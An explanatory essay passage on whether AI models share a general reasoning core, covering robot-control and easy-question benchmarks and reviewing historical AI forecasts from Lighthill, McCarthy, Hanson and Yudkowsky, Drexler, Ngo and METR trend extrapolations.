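Robot control is a harder test of transfer because it is very different from writing text. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of robot control, ahead of models built for robots, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions to a separate robot model, while Astra specified the gripper's positions itself. But it paused for seconds at a time to think, which is too slow for most work.

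Astra's lead depended on the choice of tasks. Some of RoboDojo's 42 tasks depend more on general knowledge than on dexterity, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra excelled at these but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The specialised models had the opposite strengths, so a few more precision tasks could have put one of them first.

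Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine language models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, for a total of 100 scored episodes per model.

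GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of them, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. With only five practice episodes, the models must have relied heavily on what they already knew, much as one would expect from step 3.

The results were uneven, however. In every navigation episode, all nine models walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine. Factor analysis would have to leave out the navigation and laundry results, although they are the clearest evidence of which abilities the models have.

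The main difficulty was grasping. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the language models didn't have to learn to walk. Anthropic has likewise found that models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, and do better when they supervise a controller trained to do it.

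The robot's software can matter as much as the model. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with improved ones, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Results in robot tests therefore depend partly on the specialised tools around the model, so a failure does not always show a lack of general ability.

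### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests AI models for gaps in ability on easy tasks. It has 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the exam can also measure whether a model is consistent.

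Among 18 models, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Some of this drop is inevitable, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four answers all right only 89% of the time. But the least consistent model's rate of succeeding at least once was 80 percentage points higher than its rate of succeeding every time.

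Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is a share of the errors rather than an error rate, so it depends partly on how many questions involve pictures. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, which suggests that the models often failed to detect the relevant detail.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The exam shows that such gaps exist, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

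A defender of step 4 could reply that seeing and grasping are separate from the core. A mathematician with poor eyesight may also miscount the mugs, and nobody would conclude that their reasoning is narrow. This is a reasonable defence of a shared reasoning ability, but it weakens the forecast that abilities arrive together, because a system that can design a machine can't necessarily assemble it.

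### How much the evidence supports a shared core

There is a good case for some shared ability in work that is mainly text, maths and code. The common factor remains after researchers adjust for release date or number of parameters, and training on maths alone can improve performance in other fields. The first robot results extend the case slightly, since models built mainly for other purposes could plan a robot's actions after very little practice.

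The stronger idea that one core accounts for most of what the models can do has much less support. Very broad training explains the benchmark correlations about as well as one core would, and in the experiments with code, the model improved much more in the field it practised than elsewhere. The gap between current models' abilities in reasoning and manipulation is also too large to support the claim that everything changes at a single threshold of generality.

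Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data, and checking whether the general component predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain. A company could run a cleaner experiment by removing one field from the data, training a model on the rest, and comparing how much practice that model and an untrained model of the same design need to learn the field. If the trained model needed much less practice, even for fields with little in common with the rest of the data, that would be strong evidence for a general core. Otherwise, developers can still make models broadly capable, but they will have to train each new ability separately.

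## Forecasts based on the argument and how they turned out

Another way to judge the argument is to check the forecasts people have drawn from it, some of which are decades old. One of the earliest was based on step 1, the explosive growth in the number of candidates, but the forecast was that general-purpose AI would fail.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill advised Britain's Science Research Council on AI research. He came from outside the field and spent two months studying it. His survey appeared the next year, with comments from other scientists, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

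Lighthill thought one general cause of the field's disappointments was a failure to recognise the "combinatorial explosion". If a program stores 1,000 facts and has to find five that answer a question when put in the right order, there are about 10^15 ways to pick and order them. With 2,000 facts there are about 32 times as many, so a blind search takes longer as the program stores more facts.

Lighthill observed that programs did well only when people had built into them a lot of detailed knowledge about one field. His example of success was Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules. Chess programs played like good club players, but they evaluated positions using rules that people had written. He thought that people had supplied the intelligence and that the computer had added only speed and reliability.

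He forecast that nobody would develop a highly general system that could learn to use a large body of knowledge before the end of the century. He also forecast that AI research would split over the same period into specialised fields, each more closely linked to its own applications than to the other fields.

Both forecasts held up fairly well. Some scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and machines more intelligent than people by 2000, but neither appeared. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, almost 25 years after Lighthill wrote his survey, it used evaluation rules its designers had built in by hand.

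But Lighthill also underestimated what programs could learn within a single field. He thought that recognising handwriting was completely out of reach, and that the combinatorial explosion would limit learning programs to tiny spoken vocabularies, such as the ten digits. By the late 1990s a neural network was reading handwritten amounts on millions of cheques a day, and shops sold dictation software that recognised tens of thousands of words. Terry Winograd had written a program that could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, and Lighthill wrote that extending it to much wider subjects would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion". Language models can now discuss almost anything, because they learn from examples which pieces of knowledge belong together and don't have to try the combinations.

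His forecast about general systems could therefore be right because 20th-century computers were slow and had little digital text to learn from, rather than for the reason he gave. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern rejects the broader inference that AI must be weak because the computation many problems require rises steeply as they grow. Developers can add computing power or find more efficient methods, and even a small advantage in intelligence may have large effects.

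The report had serious consequences. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the founders of AI, answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He pointed out that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He accepted step 1 but saw it as the reason to do AI research rather than a reason to give up.

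McCarthy admitted that his colleagues often invented a scheme meant to handle any problem, then published forecasts based on it that failed. He still thought that one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually, but he gave no date. Neural networks trained on text are a good candidate for that scheme, but his forecast deserves little credit because a forecast without a date can hardly fail.

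McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would play much better by 1978, and he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program of the time. He also expected that master-level chess would take more than better tree search. A program would have to recognise patterns of play and probably divide a position into subproblems, which he thought a successful Go program would certainly need to do. Deep Blue reached the top level of chess mainly through faster search with better handwritten rules. AlphaGo's networks learned to recognise patterns, but nobody gave it a separate procedure for dividing up a position.

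McCarthy knew that a chess program had to exploit structure, as step 2 requires, but he couldn't infer from this which structure would be enough. Two programs can use very different methods to succeed in similar search spaces.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what a mind needs

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They continued in person in 2011, and both debates appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Much of their disagreement was about whether a mind's power comes mainly from its design or from what it contains.

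Hanson thought a mind needs a vast number of facts, routines and strategies, and that no clever design could replace them. He compared the mind to New York, which is powerful because there is so much in it. Few people would move to a better-planned city built in the desert. His experience as an economist supported his view of the mind, because innovation usually comes from many small improvements.

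In December 2008 Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself. He thought Cyc, Lenat's large hand-built database of everyday facts, was a reasonable way to do this. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky really imagined an AI that would ignore such databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web.

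Yudkowsky compared chimpanzees with humans to argue that a small difference in design can matter enormously. Chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas as ours, and the five million years since the two lines separated were too short for evolution to build complex new machinery. Yet chimpanzees don't do better than people in any branch of science. He guessed that building a mind would take about ten more insights as important as the mathematical theory of cause and effect, and certainly not a thousand. Hanson replied that chimpanzees are hard to employ because they are not domesticated, and that most of humanity's power comes from accumulated culture.

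Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Language models learned from Wikipedia, books and the open web, much as the commenter had described, and did not need Cyc. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) also counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because a single network trained by self-play had replaced a more complicated design. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on the essay that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design with a lot of computing power beat more specialised algorithms.

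But Yudkowsky was wrong about how much computing power AI would need. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a later review of the debate, quotes his rough estimate that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Hanson thought that AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods with more computing power. His view fits the history of neural networks since 2012 much better. He also expected AI designs to become more alike, so that improvements would spread easily between them. Most leading language models now use the same basic design, the transformer, which also works for images and speech.

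The review gives Hanson a slight lead on these claims. Several commenters disagreed. One thought Yudkowsky had the better forecast about sharing, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch instead of reusing old ones. Others were divided on whether GPT-4 came from a hundred small improvements or from one or two ideas and more computing power. One reader compared such forecasts to astrology, because people still argue about whether they came true.

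Each was partly right on the question that matters most for step 4. The models needed an enormous amount of human knowledge, as Hanson said, but they learned it through one general method, without anyone building each area of competence separately. The debate's main question is still open, because no single AI has outgrown the rest of the world. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view. The transformer may be one, but computing power also increased hugely as it succeeded, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the design.

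### Drexler's services

In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each would do a limited task, and some would develop new services. He reasoned that automating AI research is the most direct route to very rapid progress, and that people could automate it piece by piece without a general self-improving agent.

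Developers have indeed automated much of their own research work, but they have built general models rather than a separate system for each service. The same models write software, prove theorems and design circuits, often with specialised tools. Training one model and selling it for many purposes costs less than training a separate model for each, and what the model learns for one purpose helps with the others.

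That counts against the forecast of separately trained services, but not necessarily against Drexler's broader view. A general model that receives a limited request, completes it and stops is providing a service in his sense. The commercial success of general models also does not show that specialised ones would have failed, because nobody has spent comparable sums on building a complete set of them.

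### Self-driving cars, medicine, law and mathematics

Ngo also argued in 2020 that where data on a task is plentiful rather than scarce, training on the task itself may be enough. He expected this approach to deliver self-driving cars first, and thought it might also work for much of medicine, law and mathematics.

Self-driving cars have developed largely as he predicted. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By then its cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads and more than ten billion in simulation, whereas a human learner needs a few thousand miles at most. By 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, and Baidu's taxis in China reached a similar number.

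These taxis work only in areas that their operators have prepared, and most privately owned cars still need an attentive driver. McCarthy made a similar distinction in 1973. He said conventional engineering could land an aeroplane on a clear, straight runway using radio signals, but landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would require AI. Driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still. A taxi company's detailed maps give its cars some of the guidance that radio signals give the aeroplane. Specialised training has been enough for busy cities, but this doesn't show it would be enough for every road in the world.

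In medicine the result is mixed. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. But doctors and patients mostly use general models for questions in ordinary language, as do lawyers.

In mathematics, the most successful method combined two approaches that Ngo had treated as alternatives: training on the task and generalisation from other tasks. Developers trained their models first on a broad range of text and then extensively on mathematical problems.

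### A trend towards less general winners

In September 2021 Ngo argued from AI's record instead of the scarcity of data. An algorithm that was essentially useless for real-world tasks had mastered chess, once considered the pinnacle of human reasoning. The systems that mastered Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding could do little else. Each time, the successful system was far less general than people had expected. Ngo forecast that this pattern would continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

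Ngo based this not only on the past record but also on his view that there is a continuous range between memorising patterns and general intelligence. In his view, a network that stores more and more patterns has to relate them to one another and draw inferences between them, so it gradually builds a model of the world. He conceded that this idea earned less credit because he had adopted it only after seeing the GPT models.

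AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it does much of the programming at the companies that develop it. The same models also write essays, control robots and play Minecraft, so they are much broader than AlphaGo, and in that sense the trend has ended. But in tests in 2026, general models from this generation almost always failed to load a dishwasher. Many people would have expected a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis to be able to do that too.

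Whether Ngo was right therefore depends on how general people expected such a system to be, and nobody had measured those expectations. The record is also biased towards challenges with a clear score, which a specialised system can practise on.

### Mathematics, nanotechnology and GPT-6

In a comment on the same document, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with the idea of something proving the Riemann hypothesis before AI could destroy the world. He did not think the same of designing nanomachinery (tiny machines that protein-based factories would build), which he called a different order of problem. Earlier that month he had allowed that a "shallow mind" of memorised patterns might prove a hard theorem. Nanomachinery, unlike a proof, would also give its designer great power over the world.

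In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky also said he doubted "Stack More Layers" alone would lead to a GPT-6 with true general intelligence. He attributed GPT-3's lack of goals to training that did not search through deep enough ways of solving problems.

A model named GPT-6 now exists, but it can't settle the matter. Since o1, OpenAI has used large-scale reinforcement learning as well as larger networks. The large gains from that training give some support to Yudkowsky's view. But nobody knows how capable the models would have become through larger networks alone, and experts still disagree about what counts as general intelligence.

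The Riemann proof came in November 2026, while no AI is known to have designed the nanomachinery Yudkowsky had in mind. This order matches his forecast, but it also fits many other views, since a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing a new molecular machine requires building it.

The proof alarmed him. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes him saying that people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the material is not immediately deadly, but the same process may soon produce uranium that is.

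This is hard to reconcile with his 2021 statement that proving the hypothesis had no path to decisive influence over the world. The two statements are compatible if the danger lies in the method rather than the proof. He now expects the method to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including developing better AI. He also thought earlier results had left open whether AI was only solving the famous problems that happened to suit it.

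The new forecast depends on verifiers rather than on the size of the search space, and it agrees with what happened in Go, mathematics and chip design. It is less clear whether the forecast applies to nanomachinery, where tests are slow. The proof can't show how well the method will work in such fields, because mathematics has the best tests.

### When would the Riemann hypothesis fall?

Yudkowsky had expected this news without saying when it would come. In December 2024 he asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, and told them to feel that way already, because the news was predictable. In 2021 he had told Ngo that the timing of such events is hard to know more than a few years ahead.

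People who did name dates were mostly far off. Zvi and Understanding AI collected several forecasts from before the announcement on 20 November 2026:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | July 2026 | A proof in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao | 35 days before | "Maybe 2050" |
| Metaculus | One week before | A proof in 2035 |
| Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts | 2026 | 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would fall by the end of the year |

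Many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts often, so Zvi thinks informed people expected a proof somewhat before 2035, though not in 2026. Claude did no better when asked about the chance of success within 40 days, answering 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. But Matt Schwartz bet at even odds in December 2024 that there would be a proof by the end of 2026, and won $200.

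The search-space argument could not have improved these forecasts, because the number of possible proofs of a given length was the same in 1859 as in 2026. At any time in between, a mathematician could have correctly said that nobody would find the proof by listing texts. How well people and machines could direct the search did change, but that cannot be inferred from the number of candidates.

Within a week of the proof, the odds on a betting market that someone would settle whether P equals NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Zvi called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

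### Computing power and sudden jumps

The argument is no better for predicting how much computation a task will need. Simon's two safes have the same number of combinations, but the one whose dials don't click at the correct setting takes 10^17 times as many tries to open. Cotra tried to avoid this problem with her evolution anchor by estimating the computation used by evolution, a search that had already succeeded, but the estimate still seems far too high.

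We also can't tell from the argument whether progress will be sudden. Yudkowsky inferred from the similarity of human and chimpanzee brains that a small change in design can cause a huge jump in ability. But Ngo argued that people probably don't think with a fundamentally new algorithm, because the brains are so alike and had so little time to diverge. Smaller adaptations may instead have let humans learn from one another, and knowledge then built up over generations. AI models learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo did not expect a later system to gain a similar advantage all at once. Both accounts are consistent with the facts about brains and with all four steps of the argument.

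Sudden jumps can also happen without any threshold of generality. Carl Shulman, who took part in the same discussion, suggested that making fewer errors per step could have disproportionate effects on long chains of reasoning. If a task has 1,000 steps that must all be right, a system that gets each one right 99% of the time completes the task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. To someone who sees only finished projects, this tenfold drop in the error rate per step would look like a new ability.

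### Forecasts from measured trends

The argument is more useful for conditional forecasts. It gives good reason to expect that a theorem prover without guidance will fail on hard problems however fast computers become, and that an agent without prior knowledge will struggle in a game where almost every trial gives the same result. It also helps identify tasks that require knowledge from elsewhere because trials are slow, expensive or uninformative and there is no good simulator, such as running a company or finding out how a new brake will wear.

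Forecasting dates requires something that can be measured repeatedly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then worked out the task length at which a model's success rate fell to 50%. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend can be extrapolated without using the number of candidate solutions. At the same rate, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a 160-hour working month would take 7.3 doublings, or a little over four years. If the doubling time halved, it would take just over two.

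The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also relies on measurements. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Before this update, the author with the shortest forecast gave a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029.

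A change of this size shows that forecasts from trends are also unreliable. Their advantage is that new measurements can reveal an error within months, whereas after 18 years people still disagree about who was ahead in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. But a trend doesn't come with an explanation of why it should continue. Ngo recalled that Yudkowsky once objected to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations of computing power for this reason, and reached a different forecast by asking what caused the trend.

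The search-space argument can supply part of that explanation. Most of METR's tasks have automatic scoring, and developers can give their models plenty of practice on similar ones. Step 3 of the argument gives a reason to expect slower progress where each trial takes months, so a doubling time measured on software tasks may be a poor guide to how soon AI can develop a jet engine or run a company.
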